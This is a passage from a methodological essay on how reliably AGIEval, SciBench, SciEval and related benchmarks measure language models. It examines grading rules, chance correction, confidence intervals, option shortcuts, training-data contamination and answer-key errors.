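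*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares four conditions: the full question, the image and options, the question and options, and the options alone. In the conditions without the image, the prompt states that none is available. This is a fair way to ask, but Asadi's result suggests that it may underestimate how many points a model can get without the image. In ordinary use, a model might answer as if it had seen an image that failed to load.

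A single attempt without the image can also make a question look easier than it is. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, gave a model three attempts at each of 522 tasks without the image. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. Many of the 67 were questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat had passed in front of or behind another boat. Random guessing has an 87.5% chance of getting such a question right at least once in three attempts, but only a 12.5% chance of getting it right every time. The 67 passes are therefore weak evidence that the images were unnecessary.

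### Undergraduate physics with diagrams

More recent models have done considerably better on university problems with pictures than GPT-4 did on SciBench. *PhysUniBench* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,304 undergraduate physics problems, each with a diagram. In the February 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% on the open-ended problems and GPT-5 scored 51.6%. On the multiple-choice problems, which are different questions, GPT-5.2 scored 55.5% and GPT-5 scored 63.6%.

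The PhysUniBench team used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to choose the benchmark's problems. It had Qwen attempt each one 16 times, removed those Qwen solved easily, and turned difficult ones into multiple-choice questions. This selection puts Qwen at a disadvantage against every other model, including those that can't process images. Qwen scored 32.9% on the multiple-choice problems, slightly less than the 34.1% of DeepSeek V3, a text-only model, but this is weak evidence that the diagrams hardly matter. A fairer test would give Qwen a new set of problems both with and without the diagrams.

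## How much do answer format and grading change a score?

A program turns a language model's text into a score. It limits the length of the reply, finds the answer, compares it with the key and averages the results. Each of these steps can change the score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### From a reply to an answer

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured several of these effects by changing one setting at a time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K with different limits on the length of its replies. It got 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 51.55% with a limit of 256, because the shorter limit cut off 59.2% of the replies. When Verma turned on the model's extended reasoning and kept the 256-token limit, the reasoning used up all the tokens and accuracy fell to 8.4%. Zhong and colleagues allowed 2,048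 tokens in AGIEval, which a current reasoning model could easily exceed on a hard problem.

A grading program has to find the answer in each reply. Verma marked one fixed set of replies to GSM8K with three rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. The third rule was to search for an equals sign or phrases such as "answer is". It often picked up an intermediate result, and gave 54.59%. Even the last-number rule can go wrong. If a question asks for daily pay and the reply ends "$18 a day, or $126 a week", the rule picks 126.

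For multiple-choice questions, a program can read the letter in the model's reply or check which letter the model gives the highest probability. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% in three sensible set-ups. It scored 21.1% when the program read the probabilities at a point where the model would not normally put its letter. That mistake is easy to notice because the score is below chance. The order of worked examples can cause errors that are harder to notice. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

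Formatting may also have affected AGIEval's results. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 scored 47.7% on the MATH problems without worked examples and 25.3% with them. ChatGPT, which normally did much worse, scored 30.1% with examples. Zhong and colleagues had found that chat models struggled to follow the pattern of the examples in the chat interface. They therefore tested ChatGPT through a different interface, but could not do the same with GPT-4. GPT-4's drop seems more likely to come from a mismatch in format than from a loss of mathematical ability.

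### Allowing for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With k options per question, its accuracy a will be p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives the usual correction for chance:

p = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

GPT-4 scored 34.4% on the LSAT's analytical puzzles, which have five options. The corrected score is (0.344 − 0.2)/0.8, or 18%.

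The correction assumes that a model either solves a question or guesses at random among all five options. A model that could always rule out two options, and guessed among the other three, would score 33.3%. Its corrected score would be 16.7%, even though it had not fully solved any question. GPT-4's 18% could therefore mean that it solved about 41 of the 230 questions, or that it solved hardly any but was good at eliminating options.

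### Questions with several right answers

In the first version of AGIEval, some questions in gaokao physics and the lawyer exam had more than one correct option. Four options can form 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets, so a model that picks a set at random has a 6.7% chance of choosing the right one. If the marking requires the complete set, a model that always guesses a single letter has a 25% chance on single-answer questions and no chance on the others.

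The lawyer exam scores are hard to interpret because the chance level is uncertain. If about half the questions have several answers, as in the full JEC-QA dataset, guessing a single letter would score about 12.5%. Corrected for that chance level, GPT-4's 29.8% on legal cases would be 20%. It would be 25% if the chance level were 6.7%, and only 6% if it were the 25% that readers may assume for four options.

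In version 1.1 of AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues allowed only one answer per multiple-choice question, updated gaokao chemistry, biology and physics with questions from 2023, and corrected some annotations. Allowing only one answer would double the score from guessing one letter on the lawyer exam, from 12.5% to 25%, so a model could score higher on version 1.1 without knowing any more law. The project's leaderboard still ranks results from both versions together, with an asterisk for the older ones. In one table, GPT-3.5-Turbo is just above Qwen-7B, but the order means very little because the first scored 46.0 on version 1.1 and the second 45.6 on version 1.0. The English datasets did not change, so scores on those remain comparable across versions.

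### One benchmark in two programs

Researchers often run AGIEval with a ready-made evaluation program instead of the original code. Two public programs, Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute and the open-source toolkit EvalScope, implement it differently.

| | Inspect | EvalScope |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Eight English tasks, without gaokao English | All 20 tasks, in both languages |
| SAT English without passages | Available as a separate task | Included as a 21st subset |
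| Questions with several answers | None | Lawyer exam and gaokao physics |
| Chain of thought by default | No | Yes |
| Worked examples by default | None | None |
| Marking of MATH answers | A language model judges whether two answers are equivalent | A check of mathematical equivalence |

EvalScope lists 8,269 AGIEval items, 207 more than the 8,062 in the AGIEval paper. The control without passages adds 206 items. EvalScope also has nine more LSAT reading questions and eight fewer gaokao history questions.

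GPT-4's scores from 2023 indicate how much the default prompt could matter. On the seven English multiple-choice exams that both programs include, excluding the control, GPT-4 averaged 63.6% when it answered directly and 73.1% when it used a chain of thought. A paper could report either number as "AGIEval English, zero-shot". The difference is probably smaller for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning anyway.

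### When is a number close enough?

Wang and colleagues accept a SciBench answer if it is within 5% of the reference answer. Some margin is reasonable because rounding constants and intermediate results can slightly change a correct answer, but the same 5% applies to problems with an exact answer. For example, four different letters can be arranged in 24 ways, but a model that answers 25 would be marked correct because it is off by 4.2%.

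The 5% rule can also reject an answer reached by the correct method. In the Planck problem, the textbook's answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. A student who uses the correct formula but rounds the three physical constants to 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴, 3.00 × 10⁸ and 1.38 × 10⁻²³ gets 1.94 × 10⁻¹⁶. SciBench would mark this wrong because it is more than 7% too low. The difference is that large because the rounding error is in an exponent.

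Lowering the tolerance to 2% would reject the answer of 25, but also more answers that are off only because of rounding. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) instead rounds the correct answer to the number of significant figures in the model's answer, then requires an exact match. This rule would accept 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the Planck problem but reject the more accurate 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶.

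SciBench converts answers to three decimal places, which can make the answer key inaccurate for small numbers. If a textbook prints an answer as 0.0014, the key becomes 0.001. A model that answers 0.0014 is then marked wrong because its answer is 40% above the key, while a model that answers 0.001 passes. This doesn't happen if the textbook prints 1.4 × 10⁻³, because SciBench moves the power of ten into the unit and stores 1.4.

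Moving the power of ten into the unit can cause grading errors. GPT-4's faulty working on the Planck problem ended in 4.39. If it had ended in 2.10, GPT-4 would have received the mark for an answer that was wrong by 16 orders of magnitude, because the unit would have supplied the missing 10⁻¹⁶. A model that wrote out 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶ in full could be marked wrong if the program compared the whole number with the stored 2.10.

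For fill-in questions, Zhong and colleagues require an exact match with the key. This avoids the problem with 24 and 25, but a grading program needs rules to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

### How precise is a score?

The averaging method also changes a score. SciBench's overall score weights every problem equally, and GPT-4's best result was 43.2%. If each of the ten textbooks counted equally, as each exam does in AGIEval, the same answers would score 41.1%.

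A larger uncertainty comes from the number of questions. If n questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of an accuracy p is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. SciBench's published text-only results for Levine's *Quantum Chemistry* appear to rest on 34 problems, so each is worth 2.9 points. GPT-4-Turbo solved 12, or 35.3%. Its standard error is 8.2 points, and the interval runs from about 19% to 51%. GPT-4's 26.5% is well inside that range, so this textbook alone can't show which model is better at quantum chemistry.

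Even that interval relies on an approximation that works poorly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. For 12 out of 34, the Wilson interval is about 21% to 52%, close to the usual one. But LLaMA-2-7B solved none of the 34 problems zero-shot, so the usual formula gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is a much more sensible 0% to 10%.

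Scores on SciBench as a whole are more precise. With 583 problems, GPT-4's 43.2% has an interval of roughly 39% to 47%. GPT-4-Turbo's best score was 42.4%, only five problems lower. Researchers should compare the two models problem by problem to judge a difference this small. If GPT-4 alone solved 55 problems and GPT-4-Turbo alone solved 50, the gap could easily be due to chance. If they disagreed on only five problems and GPT-4 solved all five, the evidence would be stronger. Even then, if the models were equally good, one or the other would solve all five one time in 16.

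These calculations treat every question as independent, but several LSAT questions can share one puzzle, and one mistake about the puzzle may make a model miss them all. For GPT-4's 34.4% on 230 analytical questions, the interval assuming independence is 28% to 41%. If there were five questions per puzzle and GPT-4 always got all five right or all five wrong, the test would contain only 46 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 21% to 48%. The real uncertainty probably lies between these extremes. SciBench also has some linked questions, because Wang and colleagues split some textbook problems into separate items.

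*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that question-and-answer evaluations rarely include confidence intervals. The main results of AGIEval and SciBench don't include them either, so readers have to work them out from the number of questions.

### Answering without the question

The correction for chance assumes that the options contain no clues to the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B to choose the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on the benchmark's training set and tested it on the test set. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained it on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

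| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2, on common misconceptions | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, without question or image | Up to 10 | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro added options to MMLU's questions, which lowered the score expected from random guessing but made the correct answer easier to recognise. Chandak and colleagues suspect this is partly because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers. SciEval could have the same weakness because GPT-4 wrote its wrong answers, but Chandak and colleagues did not test it.

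Their experiment shows that the options contain clues, but it doesn't show that models normally rely on them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model given the question may not need such clues.

Choosing correctly without the question can also take knowledge. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might use a shallow trick and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and choose the can for that reason. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

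They then read 180 of the models' written explanations. In some, the model relied on shallow tricks, but in many it recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model tried to guess the ARC question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. A written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is only moderate evidence, but it is enough to show that options-only accuracy is a poor measure of how flawed a benchmark is.

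*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a question as having a shortcut only if models answered it correctly from the options alone and failed to guess what it asked. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of questions flagged from 83% to 6%. The audit also included two of AGIEval's sources, the SAT mathematics questions and AQuA-RAT. Ten models averaged 77% on the SAT questions with shortcuts and 78% on the others. For AQuA-RAT, the figures were 75% and 76%. Such shortcuts probably add little to AGIEval's scores on these two tasks, though the audit did not cover the LSAT or the Chinese exams.

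Scores were more clearly associated with how well the questions were written. The models averaged 68% on AQuA-RAT questions that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions, and 81% on the rest. The badly written questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

### What options add when the question is there

Raman and colleagues asked 27 models the same questions from 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Most large models scored 30 to 40 points higher with options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without them, so it had less to gain. Guessing among four options whenever it didn't know the answer would have raised its score to 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so blind guessing does not account for the whole gap.

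A model can calculate an answer that isn't listed and then choose the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Models can also test each option against the question, or look for a mistake when their answer isn't listed. Some of the difference in scores may come from grading, because a grading program that doesn't use a language model can reject a correct free-form answer written in an unexpected form.

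It also matters when models see the options. When they had to finish reasoning first, their multiple-choice scores predicted free-response performance well. This order is harder to enforce with reasoning models, which can start reasoning again once the options appear.

### Letting a model mark free answers

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*, which removes the options and has a second model decide whether the free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. A model asked to judge an answer without the reference has to solve the problem itself.

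They first tested the method on hard MATH problems, whose answers a program can reliably check. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Way of marking Qwen2.5-7B on MATH | Agreement with the correct marks (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
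| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the reference answer graded answers far better than a very large one without it. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often credited the model on different questions, so average scores alone are not enough to compare them.

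For questions answered in words, people marked 800 free-form responses on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. When recent models marked responses using the reference answer, they agreed with the human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Removing the answer options lowered scores on the selected GPQA questions by more than 20%, and the best model tested reached about 60%. The ranking of models also changed, so the drop was not the same for every model.

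Answer matching doesn't work for every question. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, which left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or listing several answers.

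SciEval looks like a good candidate for this method because most of its fixed questions had no options until GPT-4 added them. Researchers could remove those options and use the shortened answers as references, after checking that each question has only one correct answer. SciBench is easier to grade without a model because its textbook answers are single numbers, but choosing a tolerance for each problem would improve the grading.

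## Could models have seen the questions, and are the answer keys right?

A correct answer is good evidence of ability only if the model hadn't already learned it from a copy of the test and the answer key is right. Neither condition is certain for AGIEval, SciBench or SciEval.

### How a question gets into training data

Many of the questions were online before a benchmark used them, because exam bodies publish old papers and websites post solutions. The benchmark then adds another copy with the answers attached. Zhong and colleagues also released the tested models' replies to AGIEval, including GPT-4's. AI agents that can search the web may find the questions or answers during the test, a problem that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) tries to detect.

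Training on a reworded copy of a test question can also help a model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found such examples for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of programming contest problems. The filters that AI developers normally use to remove test questions each caught at most 6.5% of these examples.

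They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. When such duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimated to be the natural rate, accuracy on the untrained half still rose by 10 to 11 points. These were coding and logic tests, so the effect may differ for exam questions. But practice questions for the LSAT or the gaokao closely imitate the real ones, so they could plausibly have a similar effect.

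### Which test was most exposed?

AGIEval was probably the most exposed, because it uses old LSAT papers and gaokao and SAT questions that were already online with solutions. Zhong and colleagues also took its lawyer-exam questions from the training set of JEC-QA, because the test set isn't public. A developer who trained a model on JEC-QA in the normal way would therefore have trained it on those questions. GPT-4 still got only about 30% of them right, so exposure doesn't guarantee a high score.

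In version 1.1 of AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues updated the gaokao science questions with ones from 2023. This helped guard against prior exposure to the questions only in models trained before those exams.

Most of SciEval's fixed questions come from Socratic, where anyone can read the original answers. GPT-4 wrote new wrong options, so a model could not have memorised the correct letter before Sun and colleagues released the benchmark, but it could have memorised the answer. SciEval also has regenerated questions, which guard against memorisation only in their own part of the test.

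When SciBench came out, models had probably seen less of it than of the other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues took problems from textbook PDFs, which lowers the risk of exposure but doesn't remove it, because AI developers can convert PDFs too, and students may post solutions to popular textbooks. The team then published the problems and answers as text, which removed most of this protection when testing later models. Keeping the university exams closed is a better precaution, as long as nobody leaks them.

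### What did Meta find in its own training data?

The most direct evidence on AGIEval comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta compared the benchmark with Llama 3's training data. Meta counted a question as contaminated if enough of its tokens belonged to eight-token runs that also appeared in the training data. By this measure, 98% of AGIEval was contaminated.

Meta then calculated an estimated performance gain, a measure from Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*:

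estimated gain = accuracy on all questions − accuracy on clean questions.

The gain was 8.5 points for the smallest Llama 3 model, 19.9 for the middle one and 16.3 for the largest. The middle model scored 64.6% on AGIEval, so it would have scored about 45% on the clean questions.

I would not subtract 20 points from anyone's AGIEval score on this basis. Meta's error margins imply a test of about 2,500 questions, roughly the size of the English part of AGIEval, and only about 50 of those are clean. With so few, the 95% interval around a score of 45% is about plus or minus 14 points. Meta also chose the contamination cut-off that gave the largest significant gain, which tends to exaggerate the result. The clean questions may also be harder. As Singh and colleagues note, this kind of comparison shows only a correlation.

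The 98% figure is also easy to misread, because a match can come from a different question or from a passage that quotes a well-known text. For example, "Which one of the following, if true, most" is already eight words long, and similar phrases appear in many LSAT questions.

A stricter method can produce very different results. *MathPile* (2023) searched a collection of mathematical training text for exact copies of lines from several benchmarks, including AGIEval's SAT mathematics questions. It reported 23 questions from MATH and two from MMLU, but none from AGIEval. That was a different collection of text, and exact matching misses copies that differ by even one character.

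No outside team appears to have published a similar test for SciBench or SciEval.

### Looking for memorisation from outside

Researchers usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its output. They can give it the start of a question and see whether it completes it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this method on two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and reported strong signs of contamination in both. This test would miss a model that has memorised an answer but can't reproduce the question.

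Contamination tests can also flag questions that a model hasn't memorised. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid a wrong option in MMLU questions and asked six models to fill it in. DeepSeek-R1 produced at least a partial match 76.6% of the time. A match doesn't prove that a model remembers the question, because if the visible options are 10, 20 and 40 metres, it could guess "30 metres" without having seen the question before.

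Another test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a random order. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tried this test on deliberately contaminated models, some contaminated with translated questions. The test failed to detect contamination in most of these models.

Changing the numbers or the order of the options is more common. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) explains that a model that has seen only the original questions should do much better on those than on the altered ones. This comparison can detect memorised answers but not memorised methods. In SciBench's problem about the growing pile of ore, a model that has memorised the solution can put in a new height and follow the same steps. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore changed competition problems so that the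 original method no longer worked.

Small score changes are hard to interpret. In *EngiBench* (2025), average accuracy on basic engineering problems fell from 82.9% to 81.5% after small changes in wording or numbers. The paper attributes this partly to memorised phrasing, but a drop of 1.4 points is weak evidence. In *AtmosSci-Bench* (2025), two reasoning models' scores on the original atmospheric science questions were about one standard deviation from their average on altered versions. The paper calls this a notable shift, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, a difference at least that large occurs by chance about a third of the time.

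A model whose score doesn't drop on altered questions may still have seen the originals. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed or reordered words in test questions and found no link between how well models handled the changes and three indicators of contamination. Models did well on altered questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, because they could answer many of them from general biomedical knowledge.

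The most convincing method is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a re-creation of the GSM8K maths problems, on which accuracy fell by up to 8%. It is difficult to make sure that the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

### Changing Chinese exam questions

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024; not the LogiQA team) tried several of these methods on the same exam questions. It used M3KE, a benchmark of 20,477 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, similar to the gaokao part of AGIEval. It tested six small models on the original questions, the options alone, questions with shuffled options, and questions reworded by GPT-4. The table shows the results for natural sciences.

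| Model, accuracy in % | Original | Options only | Options shuffled | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1-6B | 25.5 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 45.2 | 27.1 | 45.1 | 38.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 44.3 | 25.5 | 42.7 | 32.3 |
| InternLM-7B | 45.0 | 27.6 | 43.9 | 37.3 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 42.7 | 24.1 | 39.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 45.7 | 27.0 | 44.1 | 37.4 |

Shuffling the options lowered the five newer models' scores by at most 3.4 points, so they had not just memorised the answer letters. Rewording the questions lowered their scores by 7 to 14 points. In social sciences, Baichuan2's score fell from 59.9% to 33.5%.

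Such large drops could mean that the models relied on memorised wording, or that GPT-4 left out conditions or changed the meaning of some questions when it rewrote them. The paper describes no check of the rewritten questions, and a human review of even 100 would have made the result much more informative.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ChatGLM1 may have trained on some of these questions, because it did no worse without them. I don't find this persuasive. ChatGLM1 scored 25.5% on the original natural science questions, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to fall.

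They also found that later versions of ChatGLM were better at completing the questions and options. This may be a sign of memorisation, but better language models are generally better at predicting text. Even after the team trained ChatGLM1 on the whole benchmark, it mostly scored below the later versions, so their higher scores need not come from leaked questions.

### Testing models on new olympiads

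New exams offer a cleaner test, as GAOKAO-Eval showed with the 2024 gaokao. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly used papers from thirteen physics, chemistry and biology olympiads, released between 2023 and 2026. Most of the problems have several parts and need long written solutions. The models answered one part at a time, and a language model marked the physics and chemistry answers using the official marking schemes, giving credit for correct steps. Olympiad medallists also marked five models' answers on two 2025 exams, and the total marks given by two language-model judges were within one point of theirs.

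The main experiment tested fourteen models released between December 2025 and May 2026. The 2025 exams from the international physics and chemistry olympiads (IPhO and IChO) were already public by then, while the 2026 exams came out in July 2026, after all the models had been released. If leaked questions had strongly raised the 2025 scores, the 2026 scores should have been lower.

| Model | IPhO 2025 (of 30) | IPhO 2026 (of 30) | IChO 2025 (of 60) | IChO 2026 (of 60) |
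|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | 29.75 | 48.95 | 54.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.41 | 29.75 | 47.98 | 54.91 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.52 | 29.75 | 41.28 | 46.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.10 | 29.75 | 35.82 | 48.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.29 | 26.05 | 44.49 | 45.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.94 | 21.95 | 31.70 | 31.87 |

All fourteen models scored higher on both 2026 exams, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that contamination had no effect in 2025. The 2026 exams may have been easier, and Zhao and colleagues changed the marking system. They also gave eight of the models the original images for the 2026 exams, whereas all fourteen had received only text for the 2025 exams. The images probably don't explain much of the rise, because the six models without them improved as well. In a separate experiment, replacing images with accurate descriptions lowered scores by only about one point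 out of 100.

Zhao and colleagues don't know exactly when each model's training data ended, or whether developers updated the models later, but they identify one clear case of a model that came out before the exams it took. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, a few weeks before that year's IPhO and IChO. The medallists gave it 24.1 out of 30 in physics and 36.71 out of 60 in chemistry, just above the gold medal thresholds of 23.4 and 36.6. So a model could score at about gold medal level without having seen the questions.

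Scores also varied widely within a subject. Across all the chemistry exams, the models earned 78.4% of the marks in physical chemistry but only 34.7% in stereochemistry, which deals with the arrangement of atoms in space. They often recognised the type of reaction but got the exact structure wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhao and colleagues had medallists check the official answers after converting the exams to text. AGIEval, SciBench and SciEval are much larger than a single olympiad, and nobody appears to have published a full audit of their answer keys.

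The AGIEval project page doesn't give the number of annotation errors corrected in version 1.1, and any errors in the unchanged English questions remain. In SciBench, a model that answers the code-word problem as printed, without the missing condition, could be marked wrong.

SciEval's answer keys have more possible sources of error. A Socratic user may have given a wrong answer, GPT-4 may have dropped an important detail when it shortened the answer, or a option GPT-4 wrote as wrong may be correct. For example, if a question asks for a unit of energy, the key is "joule" and GPT-4 adds "watt-second" as a wrong option, the question has two correct answers because the units are equal. The manual check by Sun and colleagues may have missed some of these errors.

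Official exams contain errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the answer keys of three statistics exams by reviewing every multiple-choice question that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among 25 questions in a high-school exam and none in the other two exams. This method takes little work, but it can't find a wrong key that matches the answers of two or more models.

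Errors can be much more common in very difficult tests, because fewer people can check the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles, and the answer key used 10 million, although 1 million is equally standard.

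*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam. The reviewers accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions may have concerned the wording or the worked solution, so not all 1,143 answer keys were necessarily wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. Some of this gain may come from the review method, because the reviewers used models' answers to help find errors and so were more likely to notice a wrong key when it had lowered models' scores.

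### How a wrong key can reward memorisation

If the answer key is wrong for 50 of a test's 1,000 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, because those 50 answers will be marked wrong.

Suppose a weaker model can solve 80% of the questions but has memorised the keys to 800 of them, including 40 of the wrong keys. It gets all 800 of those right according to the key. Of the other 200 questions, 190 have a correct key, and it solves 152 of them. Its total is 952, or 95.2% (ignoring any mistakes that happen to match a wrong key).

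| Model | Score with 50 wrong keys | Score with the keys corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 95.0% | 100% |
| Weaker model that memorised 800 keys | 95.2% | 92.0% |

The weaker model ranks first until someone corrects the keys. More generally, let e be the share of wrong keys, s the share of questions the weaker model can solve, and m the share of keys it has memorised. It beats the ideal model if

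m + (1 − m)(1 − e)s > 1 − e.

If 5% of the keys are wrong (e) and s is 80%, the model has to memorise just over 79% of the keys. If 16% are wrong, as in the physics sample from Humanity's Last Exam, memorising about 51% is enough.

Known errors in an answer key can also help researchers detect contamination. If a model repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers, especially numbers that no common mistake would produce, it has probably seen the key. SciBench would suit this test well because its answers are numbers, but someone would first have to find the errors in its key.

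## How much of a score is recalled fact and how much is reasoning?

A model scores zero on a science question whether it never learned a necessary fact, knows the fact but fails to recall it, or has every fact it needs and then makes a faulty step. GPT-4's miscalculation in the Planck problem was a failure of the third kind.

The AGIEval and SciBench teams read wrong answers to find out why models failed, which reveals little about how models reached the correct ones. Researchers have since tried four other ways to separate recall from reasoning: classifying the questions, varying how long a model works on them, giving the model the facts, and pairing questions that require the same reasoning steps but different facts.

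### Classifying the questions

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, classified 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks. They called a question knowledge-heavy if it can be answered by recalling a single fact, such as which gene regulates the hardening of dentin in teeth. Reasoning-heavy questions take several steps. One describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and is pale, sweating and wheezing, with small pupils. Answering it requires inferring pesticide poisoning from these signs and then choosing the antidote.

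To label so many questions, the team trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on MedXpertQA, a benchmark whose questions already had labels. On 100 questions kept out of training, PubMedBERT matched those labels 81% of the time. Two medically trained members of the team matched them 79% of the time and disagreed with each other on 18 of the 100. The classifier therefore matches the labels about as well as a person does, but people disagree fairly often about whether a question tests recall or reasoning.

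The PubMedBERT classifier labelled 32.8% of the questions across 11 benchmarks reasoning-heavy. This figure depends on the mix of benchmarks, because a third of the questions come from MedMCQA, where only 8.5% are reasoning-heavy. Weighting the benchmarks equally would raise the share to 41.5%. The classifier may also undercount, since it labelled 68% of MedXpertQA reasoning-heavy, while the benchmark's makers labelled 76%.

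Two of the 11 benchmarks, MedQA and PubMedQA, are also in SciEval. The classifier labelled 65.4% of MedQA questions reasoning-heavy, but only 4.2% of questions in PubMedQA, the source of SciEval's research-ability questions.

The PubMedQA result is hard to accept because *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, describes PubMedQA as requiring reasoning over research texts, especially their quantitative content. For example, the question about statins and heart surgery requires the model to interpret a study's numbers rather than recall a fact. PubMedBERT was trained on exam questions and had only two labels, neither of which fits a short task that involves interpreting evidence.

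The two papers also differ on MedQA. *Medmarks* puts simple recall at about 2% of the American questions, while PubMedBERT labelled 34.6% of them knowledge-heavy. Gaps this large suggest that the measured share of recall depends as much on how recall is defined as on the questions themselves.

PubMedBERT may also rely on question length. Reasoning questions in its training data averaged 115 words and knowledge questions 64, and a rule based only on word count matched 72% of the makers' labels. Some of PubMedBERT's mistakes fit this explanation. One question described a patient with high blood sugar at length but only asked for the standard screening test for kidney damage, and PubMedBERT labelled it reasoning-heavy. It labelled a short question about a boy with bleeding joints knowledge-heavy, although answering it requires working out the disease before naming the missing clotting factor.

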